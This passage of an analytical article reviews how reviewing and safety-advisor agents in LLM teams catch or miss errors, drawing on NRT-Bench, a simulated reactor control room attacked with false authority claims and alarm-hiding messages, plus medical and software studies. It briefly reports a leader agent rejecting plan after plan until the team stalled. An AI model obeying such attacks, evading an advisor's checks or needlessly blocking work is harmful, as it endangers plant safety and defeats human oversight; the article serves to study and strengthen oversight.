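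The replay weakens Lee and colleagues' description of the Claude Haiku 4.5 advisor as markedly more willing to comply with claims of authority. In the main experiment, it lost a safety function in 50.0% of the sessions with a false claim to be the plant manager, compared with 24.2% for GPT-5.4 mini. In the replay, the rates for such sessions were 5.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 26.3% for GPT-5.4 mini. Each replay figure comes from only 19 sessions, but a general tendency to defer to authority should have appeared there too.

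The replay can't show whether the advisor's effect was real, because its 149 recordings, which the researchers selected for being clear and complete, include none from the most important condition, the steady plant with guardrails and an advisor. The contrast between 1.4% and 43.1% in that condition has therefore not been repeated with both models receiving the same messages.

#### Two more models

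The replay also included Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5, and the paper lists their results by condition. It doesn't discuss what they imply about the advisor, but three of the four comparisons are possible:

| Plant and guardrails | Gemma 4, no advisor | Gemma 4, advisor | Qwen3.5, no advisor | Qwen3.5, advisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady, off | 13.6% | 11.8% | 4.5% | 17.6% |
| Leak, off | 12.0% | 25.0% | 12.0% | 0.0% |
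| Leak, on | 11.1% | 10.0% | 11.1% | 10.0% |

Some of the changes are large, but each condition contains only 12 to 30 sessions. Gemma 4's rise from 12.0% to 25.0%, for example, is three breaches in 25 sessions compared with three in 12. Across all three comparisons, Gemma 4 had breaches in 12.2% of sessions without the advisor and 13.6% with it, while Qwen3.5 went from 9.5% to 10.2%. Both differences are about one percentage point, with standard errors of between 5 and 6 points.

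The researchers replayed each recording only in the condition it came from, so the messages also differed between sessions with and without an advisor. The replay therefore compares models fairly, but not crews with and without an advisor. Its results still resemble those of the main experiment, with large effects in both directions in individual conditions but little effect on average.

### Can outsiders check the results?

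Many of these doubts would be easy to resolve by checking the logs for whether the advisor blocked anything and how often it approved a false claim. The abstract states that the simulator, attack data and replay software are available, but an appendix describes the data release as still to come. On the sharing site Hugging Face, the listing for Lee and colleagues' paper, dated 6 July 2026, had no linked dataset on 23 July. The listing repeated the claim that the same advisor can lower the breach rate for one model and raise it for another.

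Three of the paper's five authors also have a commercial interest in the subject. They work for a company that, according to its press release, develops guardrails and tests AI systems with hostile messages (AIM Intelligence, 2026). The results show little benefit from guardrails without an advisor, which is unlikely to help the company sell them. But the results do support the view that every model needs its own adversarial testing, a service the company offers.

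### Hostile messages and honest mistakes

The paper gives no breach rate for a crew that receives no hostile messages. This omission matters little when the plant is steady, because a crew left alone has no reason to do anything drastic. During the leak, however, a crew might lose a safety function by handling the accident badly, and the results don't separate those failures from the ones the attacker caused.

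A rough comparison suggests that the messages caused most of the breaches. Without an advisor, the average breach rate rose from 23.6% in the steady plant to 26.4% during the leak with GPT-5.4 mini, and from 35.8% to 42.6% with Claude Haiku 4.5. Neither increase is clearly larger than chance would produce. If the crews had often mishandled the leak by themselves, the leak should have raised the breach rate more.

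An advisor in a real plant would spend far more time on honest mistakes, such as a reactor operator mistaking a real drop in pressure for an instrument fault. These mistakes may be easier to catch, since the advisor can compare the operator's claim with the water level and the other alarms, and nobody is adjusting the claim after each reply to make it more persuasive. NRT-Bench does not test this because its simulator is abstract and its attacks are constant.

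## Do reviewing agents catch errors in other kinds of team?

Reviewers in medicine and software mostly deal with honest mistakes, which NRT-Bench leaves out. Adding a reviewing agent in these fields has often improved answers to exam questions and the quality of written records. But in a randomised trial with more than 9,000 patients, an LLM that advised human clinicians made no clear difference to patient outcomes.

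These reviewers differ in what advantage, if any, they have over the workers. Some use the same model as the workers and differ only in their instructions. Others have a stronger model, professional training or their own view of the patient. A fair test has to count the good work a reviewer blocks or spoils as well as the errors it catches, but many studies measure that harm only indirectly.

### A dissenter with the same model

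*Silence is Not Consensus* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a reviewer whose only advantage is its prompt. The researchers wanted to prevent *silent agreement*, in which a team of medical agents settles on an answer without discussing it. In two earlier designs for such teams, this happened on 61 to 89% of difficult questions. The researchers added a "catfish agent", named after the practice of putting a catfish in a tank of sardines to keep them moving. It objects to weak reasoning in the discussion, more forcefully when the other agents agree too easily. A moderator gives the final answer.

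To measure the effect, Wang and colleagues ran GPT-4o in every role on hard questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. They also varied where the dissenter worked:

| Where the dissenter worked | Correct answers | Silent agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 36% | 61.8% |
| With the moderator only | 39% | 51.5% |
| In the team only | 44% | 33.3% |
| Both, always in a neutral tone | 45% | 23.3% |
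| Both, with an adjusted tone | 50% | 17.1% |

The rates of silent agreement cover only the medium-difficulty questions, between 30 and 43 in each row. The whole-number scores suggest that the full test had 100 questions. If so, the 14-point gain is about two standard errors, so a dissenter probably helps, but the smaller differences between rows could be chance.

One of their examples shows how an agent with no extra information can still help. A patient with kidney disease had blood pressure above target, and the team favoured replacing one of her drugs with another that protects the kidneys. The dissenter, playing a kidney specialist, pointed out that the switch would not directly treat her blood pressure and that her potassium might rise. Her blood pressure and potassium readings were in the question from the start, but the team had given them too little weight. The objection led it to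 add a blood pressure drug instead.

The 14 points are the net gain after subtracting any correct answers the dissenter talked the team out of. They don't prove that dissent is the best use of the extra computing. On the same questions, GPT-4o scored 32% alone and 48% with AFlow, a method that automatically searches for a good sequence of prompts and has no designated dissenter.

### Testers that object too little or too much

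The software teams that Sander and colleagues tested included a tester, which could accept the solver's work or send it back. Adding a tester and a summariser helped when the team ran on GPT-5-mini but not when it ran on GPT-5-nano, a weaker model. In both cases, the tester ran on the same model as the solver.

The tester using GPT-5-nano, the weaker model, sent work back in 49% of the attempts for which the researchers give figures, compared with 28% for GPT-5-mini. Yet the GPT-5-nano team solved 9.0% of tasks, slightly fewer than the single agent's 9.7%. Either its tester objected to the wrong things or its solver couldn't fix what the tester found. How often a reviewer objects is therefore a poor measure of how useful it is.

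The five-agent team also had an *approver*, which made a final assessment and seldom objected. With GPT-5-mini, this team solved about 155 of 445 attempts (34.8%). The figures on returned work cover 257 of these attempts. Even if all 155 successes were among them, 102 of the 257 failed, yet the approver sent work back in only 19. Some of the other failed attempts may have run out of time before the approver saw them, but the approver probably let many through.

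Sander and colleagues suspect that later agents accept the way earlier ones have framed a task, so once the tester has endorsed the solver's reading of the instructions, the approver has little reason to question it. The researchers recommend telling reviewers to probe and challenge the work, as the catfish agent does. Such instructions can also make reviewers too critical. In the simulated reactor restart, the leader stopped some bad plans but sometimes rejected plan after plan until the team stalled.

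### Several tiers of review

*Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) arranges LLM agents in up to three tiers, modelled on how hospitals send only some cases to their most senior specialists. The agents play roles such as nurse, physician and specialist. Each agent rates the risk of a case, states its confidence and says whether the case should go to a higher tier. Agents in the next tier can accept the case or return it with comments, and a final agent combines all the opinions.

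The researchers compared the system with one agent working alone, one agent playing all the tiers in turn, and other kinds of team. In the results below, every design ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| Test | One agent | One agent playing all tiers | Best other team | Tiered system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate replies to risky medical requests | 48.5% | 57.9% | 60.6% | 64.6% |
| Multiple-choice questions on health | 90.8% | 87.0% | 89.1% | 92.0% |
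| Triage decisions that match a stated ethical priority | 53.2% | 55.1% | 57.1% | 62.0% |
| Resisting harmful combinations of text and image | 84.7% | 89.2% | 87.4% | 90.3% |

Separate agents scored 1 to 7 points higher than one agent playing the same roles. This supports having a different agent review the operator's work instead of asking the operator to check itself. The advantage over the best other team is less certain for the risky requests, where the scores vary by 3 to 4 points. A Gemini model graded the replies to those requests, and it may have given higher scores to the kind of answer a Gemini team produces.

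The results of a fifth test can't be interpreted, because Kim and colleagues describe its score as a measure of harm, on which lower is safer, but mark their own tiered system's score as the best although it is the highest. If the description is right, the tiered system did worst. Their claim that removing the lowest tier does the most damage is based on the same test, so it is uncertain too.

They also gave the tiers models of different strengths. Putting the strongest model in the lowest tier and weaker ones above it was almost as safe as using the strongest model everywhere. The reverse order was less safe. This makes sense because the upper tiers see only what the lower ones send up. A weak agent that doesn't recognise a danger won't escalate it, however good the specialist above it is. A safety advisor would have the same problem if it waited for operators to ask for help, but not if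 it reviewed every important decision.

In a separate study, feedback from doctors raised the system's triage accuracy from 40% to 60%. The doctors brought knowledge from outside the model, which none of the added tiers could.

### A narrow check and a broad one

Google's medical system, g-AMIE, has one reviewing agent with a narrow job. The system interviews patients by text and must not give them a diagnosis or a treatment plan, which it leaves to a doctor. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett et al., 2025) describes a "guardrail agent" that reads each reply before the patient sees it. If the reply contains individual medical advice, the agent rewrites it, making up to three attempts per turn. The interviewer and the guardrail agent both use Gemini 2.0 Flash, but the guardrail agent's prompt contains a detailed definition of medical advice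 and many examples.

In 60 simulated consultations, 90.0% of g-AMIE's conversations were free of such advice. Under the same rule, the figure was 91.7% for nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 71.7% for early-career doctors. Because the comparison is with people, it doesn't separate the guardrail agent's effect from that of the interviewer's instructions, which also forbade advice. Six of g-AMIE's conversations broke the rule despite both safeguards.

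The guardrail agent can answer its question from the text of the reply alone. Judging whether a diagnosis is correct is harder, and Vedadi and colleagues gave that task to 20 experienced doctors. The doctors read each transcript, edited the proposed diagnosis and plan, and decided whether to send them to the patient. They did not know whether g-AMIE or a person had conducted the interview.

| Who did the interview and the draft | Doctor's edits improved the diagnosis |
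|---|---|
| g-AMIE | 6.7% of cases |
| Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | 16.7% of cases |
| Early-career doctors | 20.0% of cases |

The edits to g-AMIE's diagnoses made them worse in 21.7% of cases, about three times as often as they improved them. Its first choice of diagnosis was already correct in 81.7% of cases according to an automatic grader, so an edit had more chances to introduce an error than to fix one. The reviews were also slow, each taking about 60% as long as a full text consultation by a doctor.

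The doctors worked in an unfamiliar system with actors instead of patients, and Vedadi and colleagues caution that the study probably understates what clinicians can do. Still, a reviewer with more training than the worker doesn't always improve the results. If the reviewer is less accurate than the worker on the particular task, its corrections can do more harm than good, and the power to block would increase the harm.

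### An LLM that advises human clinicians

At Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya, the roles are reversed, and an LLM reviews a human's work. Most patients see a clinical officer, who has a three-year medical diploma. An LLM advisor called AI Consult reads the officer's notes at several points in the visit, for example after the officer enters a diagnosis or orders a drug. It shows a green mark if it finds no problems, a yellow mark for a moderate concern and a red alert for a serious problem. The officer must acknowledge a red alert before continuing, but makes every final decision.

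Michigan Public (2026) describes a visit in which an officer named Njeri heard an unusual sound in an infant's heart. She credited the tool, which runs on GPT-4o, with helping her notice something she would otherwise have missed. A specialist confirmed that the child had a heart defect.

#### Fewer errors in the notes

The first large study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), covered 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Penda gave the advisor to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians, and doctors who knew nothing about the experiment rated the notes from 5,666 visits. Clinicians with the advisor made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. OpenAI, which makes the model, paid for the study and helped write it.

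These are relative reductions. By calculation from the published figures, the advisor reduced treatment errors from about 57% of visits to 49%, and diagnostic errors from about 35% to 29%, so most of the errors remained.

The advisor also ran silently for the clinicians who couldn't see it. Korom and colleagues could therefore compare its final colour with the doctors' ratings across both groups:

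| Part of the visit | Error rate when red | Error rate when yellow | Error rate when green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient history | 33.3% | 22.7% | 14.5% |
| Choice of tests | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |
| Diagnosis | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
| Treatment | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |

This is one of the few direct measurements of what a reviewer misses and how often it may raise a false alarm. The doctors found errors in a third of the treatment plans that ended with a green mark and no errors in about a third of those that ended in red. For the choice of tests, the colour did not indicate whether there was an error. Some of these mismatches come from the doctors' ratings, because two doctors who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error.

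When Korom and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate the notes, the measured reduction in treatment errors grew from 13% to 22%. They suggest this happened because the clinicians had in effect written the notes to satisfy one LLM, and another LLM then graded them. Other studies that use an LLM to judge an LLM reviewer's work may overstate the reviewer's benefit in the same way.

Visits took longer with the advisor, a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it. Among patients who answered a follow-up call, 3.8% with the advisor and 4.3% without it said they felt no better, a difference that chance could easily explain.

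#### No clear effect on patients

The follow-up calls reached only about 40% of patients, so a more careful trial followed. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the advisor between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

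Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had the advisor and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers did not. But after adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the advisor. The 95% interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial is compatible with a useful benefit, no effect or slight harm.

The adjustment reverses the direction of the effect, probably because the two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. At one clinic, 585 patients saw officers without the advisor and 90 saw officers with it. At another, the numbers were 24 and 329. If failures were more common at the clinics where most patients had an advised officer, the raw totals would make the advisor look worse than it was. The estimates for individual clinics favoured the advisor at 14 of the 16, though each is very uncertain.

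The notes again looked better with the advisor. In a review of 2,000 visits, the odds of an appropriate diagnosis or treatment plan were about 70% higher. *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026), an announcement from NIHR Birmingham BRC, a research centre involved in the trial, emphasises this result in its headline. But Agweyu and colleagues found no improvement in several decisions, including antibiotic use and the treatment of high blood pressure.

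There are at least three possible reasons why better notes did not clearly lead to better health. Most patients recover whatever the officer does, so there are few failures to prevent. Officers may also have written down more without treating patients differently. And they often did not follow all of the advice. An expert panel judged 91.8% of 1,000 red-alert messages to be definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2% to be unsafe or inappropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered their choice justified in 28.4% of cases.

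The trial did not find that the advisor caused harm. The groups had similar numbers of deaths and hospital admissions, and reviewers linked none of them to the advisor. The median visit took 11 minutes in both groups, so the delay in the earlier study may have been temporary or due to how that study measured time. The model cost about four US cents per patient.

### When the reviewer sees only the worker's report

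An experiment in Kano, Nigeria, gives a reason to doubt that unused advice is the main problem and that persuading clinicians to follow more of it would help. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) asked community health workers to examine patients and draft a care plan. An LLM commented on the draft, and the health worker could revise it. A doctor then examined the same patient independently, provided the actual treatment, and compared the two versions of the plan without knowing which one was written after the LLM's comments.

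In response to the advice, health workers changed the diagnosis in 41% of cases and the prescriptions in 54%, and most found the comments helpful. Academic doctors who read only the notes also preferred the revised plans, but the doctors who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement.

The individual recommendations help to explain this. The LLM made an average of 3.75 per patient, and health workers followed about a third. For tests and prescriptions, a recommendation was about as likely to move the plan away from the doctor's as towards it. The health workers had the final say, as the senior operator does with an advisory-only advisor, but they were only slightly better than chance at picking the recommendations that moved the plan closer to the doctor's.

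The LLM's comments had similarly mixed effects on laboratory testing. They led health workers to drop some malaria tests that would have come back negative, which saves money. But they also led health workers to order tests for urinary infections and anaemia that turned out negative, and they did not significantly increase the number of illnesses detected.

Abaluck and colleagues then gave the LLM the symptoms that the doctor had recorded. This improved its advice but closed only a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the doctors'. Missing information was therefore one cause of the weak results. Poor judgement by the LLM, or poor fit with local practice, probably also contributed.

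The experiment also casts some doubt on the expert panel's high ratings of the advice at Penda. A panel working from records can check whether advice fits what the clinician wrote, but it can't notice a symptom the clinician missed. The academic doctors in Nigeria also worked from records, although theirs included the examining doctor's note. They saw an improvement that the doctors who had met the patients did not.

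An advisor in a control room has an advantage in catching errors because it can read the pressure and water level directly instead of relying on the operators' messages. It loses that advantage when its only source is another agent's report, such as a field operator's description of a valve that has no sensor. To catch errors in such a report, the advisor needs a second source, such as a new reading that it has the right to request.

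## When does an advisor merely repeat the operators' mistakes?

For a mistaken decision to get past a safety advisor, the operators have to make the error and the advisor has to miss it:

P(uncaught error) = P(operators err) × P(advisor misses it, given that they erred)

How much an advisor helps depends on what share of its own operators' errors it misses, which may be much higher than its miss rate for errors in general. Suppose the operators get 5% of important decisions wrong. An advisor that judged entirely for itself and missed 10% of errors would leave 0.5% of decisions wrong and uncaught. An advisor that repeated all the operators' mistakes would catch none of them, and the uncaught rate would stay at 5%.

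### Putting a number on dependence

Nuclear engineers faced this problem long before LLMs, because they had to estimate how often one person would catch another's error. Their best-known method is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), developed at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann gave its final form in the *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications* (1983). An analyst estimates *P*, the chance that the second person would fail when working independently, and then picks one of five levels of dependence. With *P* = 0.1 and operators who err 5% of the time, the levels give:

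| Dependence | Chance that the advisor misses the error | With *P* = 0.1 | Uncaught errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *P* | 10% | 0.5% |
| Low | (1 + 19*P*)/20 | 14.5% | 0.73% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*P*)/7 | 22.9% | 1.1% |
| High | (1 + *P*)/2 | 55% | 2.8% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 5% |

The three middle formulas can be written as *d* + (1 − *d*)*P*, where *d* is 1/20, 1/7 or 1/2. This can be read as the advisor copying the operators' judgement in a share *d* of cases and judging the rest independently. Copying never catches an error, so under high dependence (*d* = 1/2) even an advisor whose own judgement was perfect would miss half of the operators' mistakes.

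Making the advisor more capable therefore helps little under high dependence. Cutting *P* from 10% to 1% lowers the uncaught errors from 2.75% to 2.53%, while leaving *P* at 10% and reducing the dependence to moderate lowers them to 1.1%. A low-dependence advisor could miss 52% of errors on its own and still let slightly fewer through than a high-dependence advisor that misses 10% on its own.

For the human shift technical advisor, the handbook assumes low to moderate dependence on the rest of the crew when diagnosing an event, but high to complete dependence in detailed operations. It also assumes the advisor's help only from 15 minutes after the crew recognises the event. These assumptions fit a post meant for understanding accidents rather than checking each switch. *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a training course for the NRC (Kelly and Boring, 2009), uses moderate dependence for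 a closer pair: a supervisor who reads out the emergency procedure and a reactor operator who carries it out.

Analysts choose these levels largely by judgement. *Dynamic Approach to Dependency Analysis in Human Reliability Analysis* (Ahn, Heo and colleagues) notes that most later methods build on THERP and share this subjectivity. *Bayesian belief network-based HRA dependency analysis* (Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh, 2026) describes traditional methods as relying on preset levels or multipliers. Designers working with LLM agents have less need to guess, because they can run the same decision hundreds of times and count how often the advisor approves an operator's error.

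#### Dependence without any contact

Operators and an advisor that never exchange messages can still fail together, because some situations confuse them all. Suppose 90% of situations are routine, and in these the operators err 2% of the time and the advisor 5%. In the other 10%, such as a leak whose early signs look like a faulty gauge, the operators err 32% of the time and the advisor 55%. Averaged over all situations, the operators err 5% of the time and the advisor 10%.

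Even if the two agents judge each situation independently, both now fail in 1.85% of cases (0.9 × 0.02 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.32 × 0.55), almost four times the original 0.5%. In a log, these joint failures would look much like copying. An instrument that distinguishes a leak from a faulty gauge might fix the problem, but keeping the agents apart would not.

### When the advisor runs on the same model

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term *monoculture collapse* for the danger that agents built on similar models will fail on the same inputs. The NRT-Bench crew is an extreme case because it runs entirely on one model.

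Using different brands of model helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions and counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

| Set of questions | Models | Same wrong answer | If models picked wrong answers at random |
|---|---|---|---|
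| Helm, 14,042 questions | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face, 12,032 questions | 349 | 42% | 13% |

On the Hugging Face questions, agreement was about 7 percentage points higher for two models from the same company and 8 points higher for two with the same base architecture. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. A Google model and a model from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

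*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) showed that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, and that models acting as judges favour models similar to themselves.

The comparison with random picking probably exaggerates the problem. People who write exam questions include wrong answers that look right, so even unrelated models would often choose the same one. And if the official answer to a question is wrong, two models that both answer correctly will be counted as sharing an error, which could explain part of the higher agreement among accurate models. In a separate test, 20 models rated how well 60 CVs matched 30 job descriptions, a task with no planted wrong answers. The models' deviations from human ratings still correlated at about 0.65, though such ratings are subjective.

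These figures are also not miss rates, because an advisor approves an operator's error only if it makes the same error. Suppose the advisor, on its own, would misjudge half of the situations that the operators misjudge. If it gives the same wrong answer as the operators in 60% of those shared failures, it approves 30% of their errors. If it gives the same wrong answer in only a third, it approves 17%. In the remaining shared failures, the advisor objects for a bad reason, but its objection may still prompt the senior operator to recheck the gauges.

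Kim and colleagues also used models to judge other models' answers. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. It underrated more accurate models, because it marked their correct answers as wrong when they differed from its own. A designer who replaces the advisor with a different but weaker model should therefore expect it to reject some good decisions.

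Changing the advisor's instructions may not make it different enough. Wu and colleagues (2024), whose work the same paper summarises, found that neither new prompts nor more random sampling restored variety to a model's output. Their evidence includes computer code but not safety reviews, and the medical dissenter described earlier improved its team's answers with only a different prompt. Still, an advisor that differs from the operators only in its role prompt is at a serious disadvantage.

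Adding more advisors also has diminishing returns when their judgements are correlated. In a simulation of hiring, 20 employers each interviewed the top quarter of the same applicants. If the employers had ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% (0.75²⁰) would have received no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen LLM, about 20% received none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so not all of this agreement was error, but the rankings were clearly not independent.

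### When both look at the same evidence

A better or different model doesn't help if the advisor's information is wrong. An accident report in Kelly and Boring's course shows this problem among people. In November 1991, a man was about to receive radiation treatment for cancer in his nose. A physicist picked up another patient's chart from beside the console and programmed the machine from it. He and a doctor then checked the machine's printout against the same chart, found that they matched, and started the treatment.

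The doctor and the physicist had different training, but their check could only have found a typing mistake. They discovered the actual mistake after an observer casually asked how long the treatment would take. The doctor said about a minute and a half, while the physicist said more than 400 seconds. The doctor looked at the chart again and saw that it belonged to someone else. By then the patient's lips had received an unintended dose of radiation, though he had shown no ill effects when the investigators visited.

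An advisor can repeat the operators' mistakes if it checks a proposed action only against the senior operator's summary, because the summary may contain those mistakes. The advisor needs its own expectation of what should happen, such as how quickly the pressure should fall if the leak is real, and it needs to compare that expectation with the gauges.

Even an advisor that sees the gauges itself may be influenced by the operators' messages when it judges which readings are important. A newer NRC method for analysing human error, published in 2021, accounts for this influence by having the analyst work out how the first failure changes the situation in which the next person acts, rather than only assign a level of dependence. For an LLM agent, much of that situation is the text in its prompt.

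### When the advisor gives way in discussion

An advisor that would have found the error by itself may drop its objection after reading several confident messages from the operators. Reid and colleagues call this *conformity bias*, and it is one way for a team to reach the false consensus described earlier. It requires messages, unlike monoculture collapse, in which copies of the same model can make the same mistake without communicating.

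Another case in Kelly and Boring's course resembles the reactor operator who mistakes a real drop in pressure for an instrument fault. In November 1992, a clinic was treating an 82-year-old woman for cancer by placing a radioactive source in her body through a set of thin tubes. The staff could not get the source into the fifth tube and stopped the treatment. A radiation monitor in the room was flashing red. Three technologists and a doctor knew about the alarm, but they believed the monitor was faulty and reset it. None of them used the available portable radiation meter.

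The source stayed in the patient for almost four days. She died the day after it came out, and the NRC's medical consultant concluded that the radiation had probably contributed to her death. The report doesn't describe how the staff came to agree that the monitor was broken. One person may have persuaded the others, or all four may have thought so from the start. Either way, four people gave no more protection than one, and a single independent measurement would have shown whether the monitor was working.

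The same uncertainty affects studies of LLM teams. The medical agents that settled difficult questions without discussion may have been conforming, or, as copies of one model, they may have reached the same answer separately.

A designer can tell these explanations apart by asking the advisor for its judgement twice, once with only the plant's readings and once after it has read the operators' reasoning. As an invented example, suppose that with only the readings, the advisor misses 10% of errors in general and 30% of the errors made by operators on the same model. After reading those operators' reasoning, it misses 55% of their errors. The shared model and the difficulty of the cases would then account for the rise from 10% to 30%, and the operators' messages for the rise from 30% to 55%. The overall rise from 10% to 55% would match high dependence on the THERP scale. The second judgement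 could also be better than the first if the operators' reasoning contains useful facts.

### Do different models fail in different places?

NRT-Bench offers some evidence that different models fail on different attacks. Lee and colleagues replayed 149 recorded attacks against four crews, each running on a different model. The attacks led to 17 breaches with GPT-5.4 mini, 13 with Claude Haiku 4.5, 18 with Gemma 4 and 17 with Qwen3.5. Fifty attacks breached at least one crew, and none breached all four. The researchers describe the models' failures as "nearly disjoint" and conclude that model diversity may matter as much as the strength of each model.

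If the failures had been completely disjoint, with no attack breaching more than one crew, the 65 breaches would have come from 65 different attacks. If they had been nested, with the weaker crews failing wherever the stronger ones did, they would have come from only 18. The actual figure of 50 is closer to disjoint, but a better comparison is with four crews that fail independently at these rates:

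| Crews breached by the same attack | Attacks observed | Expected if failures were independent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 93.8 |
| One | 37 | 46.0 |
| Two | 11 | 8.4 |
| Three | 2 | 0.7 |
| Four | 0 | 0.02 |

The observed numbers come from the paper's tallies of shared and unshared failures, and the expected numbers are calculated from the four breach counts. If the crews failed independently, about 55 attacks would breach at least one crew and almost none would breach all four. No attack defeated every crew, which is what we should expect when each crew fails about 11% of the time.

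The failures overlapped slightly more than independent failures would. Across all pairs of crews, there were 17 shared breaches, where independence predicts 10.6, a difference of about two standard deviations. An attack that breached one crew also breached a given other crew 17% of the time, compared with 11% for attacks in general. On the THERP scale, with *P* at 11%, this falls between low dependence (15%) and moderate dependence (24%).

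That would be encouraging for a designer who wants to use a different model for the advisor, but Lee and colleagues needed to replay the attacks to the same model twice, and they did not. If breaches depend largely on chance, because small differences in wording change how a session unfolds, a second run of GPT-5.4 mini might share only about two of its 17 breaches with the first. The model would then look "nearly disjoint" from itself. If the second run instead produced the same 17 breaches, the differences between models would be real. The researchers fixed the random seed and attribute the remaining variation to the companies' hosted services, but they don't measure how much it affects the outcome.

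Their planned data release could provide part of the answer. It is supposed to record how each attack ended against the model it was made for, so anyone could compare that result with the same model's result in the replay.

Lee and colleagues also note that each model had a different weak spot, but these figures come from only 13 to 20 attacks of each kind. The most extreme result was Gemma 4's seven breaches in 18 attempts to hide pressuriser alarms. Luck alone would produce a result that extreme somewhere among the 36 combinations of model and kind of attack roughly one time in ten.

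#### Why the unanimous panel is an upper bound

Lee and colleagues use these results to estimate how well a panel of all four models could do if an action went ahead only when every model independently allowed it. No attack breached all four crews, so they calculate that the panel would have blocked all 50 successful attacks. They call this an "oracle-style upper bound" because a real panel would face delay, cost, disagreements, similar prompts and attackers who adapt to it.

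The calculation also makes the generous assumption that a crew that avoided a breach would have vetoed the action that caused another crew's breach. Each crew ran its own copy of the plant, so the four models never voted on the same action. A crew that avoided a breach may never have considered the other crew's action, so its result doesn't show that it would have vetoed that action if asked.

Requiring unanimous approval from a panel can also cause harm. If each of four members independently rejects a necessary safety injection 10% of the time, the panel blocks it 34% of the time (1 − 0.9⁴). Even against attacks, the panel's record of zero failures in 149 is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2%.

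A pair of models is closer to one crew with one advisor. On average, an attack breached a single crew 10.9% of the time and both members of a pair 1.9% of the time. Under the same generous assumptions, an advisor that runs on a different model and has a binding veto might therefore stop up to five in six breaches. Without the missing replay, nobody can say how much of that gain a second copy of the operators' own model would provide.

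### Making the advisor more independent

The simplest change is to run the advisor on a different model, but the fact that another company made the model is only weak evidence that it will make different mistakes. Designers should test candidate pairs on simulated accidents and choose an advisor that catches the errors the operators make. By the THERP arithmetic, a somewhat less accurate advisor can be the better choice if its mistakes differ enough from the operators' mistakes.

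Where possible, the advisor should use instruments that the operators did not rely on, because separate data protects against errors that every model would make. If the pressure gauge may be faulty, a second model reading the same gauge adds little. The water level, the containment readings or a field operator's inspection of the pipe could show whether water is escaping.

The message bus can withhold the operators' messages until the advisor has posted its own assessment, so that the advisor judges the situation before it reads their view. The log will record which came first. The advisor can then read the operators' reasoning and revise its assessment, with both versions on record. This needn't delay the crew much if the advisor updates its assessment as new readings arrive, because it will usually have one ready when an operator proposes an action. A current assessment also helps when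 the operators propose nothing, because an advisor that reviews only proposed actions would then have nothing to review. If the advisor has already concluded that the plant needs safety injection, the crew's decision to wait shows up as a disagreement.

Judging first can't fill a gap in knowledge that both agents share, and using a different model can't correct a false reading. No experiment described here compares these measures in a control-room team, so it is unknown how much each would reduce uncaught errors.

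A more independent advisor also raises more false objections. Suppose the operators are right 95% of the time, and a fully independent advisor catches 90% of their errors but wrongly objects to 10% of their good decisions. Out of 1,000 decisions, it will raise 45 justified objections and 95 mistaken ones. About two-thirds of its warnings will be wrong, and the senior operator will have to work out which to follow.

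## Do operators act on the advisor's warnings?

A correct warning protects the plant only if it changes a decision in time. It can fail because the advisor never sends it, because nobody reads it before the action, or because the senior operator reads it and goes ahead anyway. The losses at each step multiply. Suppose an advisor recognises 90% of the operators' errors and sends a warning about 90% of those, and the senior operator reads 90% of the warnings in time and accepts 60% of the ones it reads. The crew then avoids 44% of its errors (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.6). Even if the advisor recognised every error, the crew would avoid only 49%.

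The breach rates in NRT-Bench combine all of these steps, so they can't show where a warning was lost. Other experiments and one well-documented nuclear event provide more detailed evidence about the steps.

### Knowledge that stays with one agent

Psychologists study unshared knowledge with *hidden-profile* tasks. Everyone in a group knows some facts that favour a wrong answer, and each member also knows a fact that the others don't. The right answer becomes clear only when they combine what they know.

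Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built 65 such tasks for LLM agents. In one, four agents choose between a city across a bridge, a town beyond a tunnel and a school on a hill. All four know that the city and the town are well prepared and that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to the hill. Only one agent knows that the river is just below the bridge, and only one knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. The other two hold facts about a supply truck heading for the tunnel and a fire blocking the truck. Together these facts favour the hill, but no single fact settles the question.

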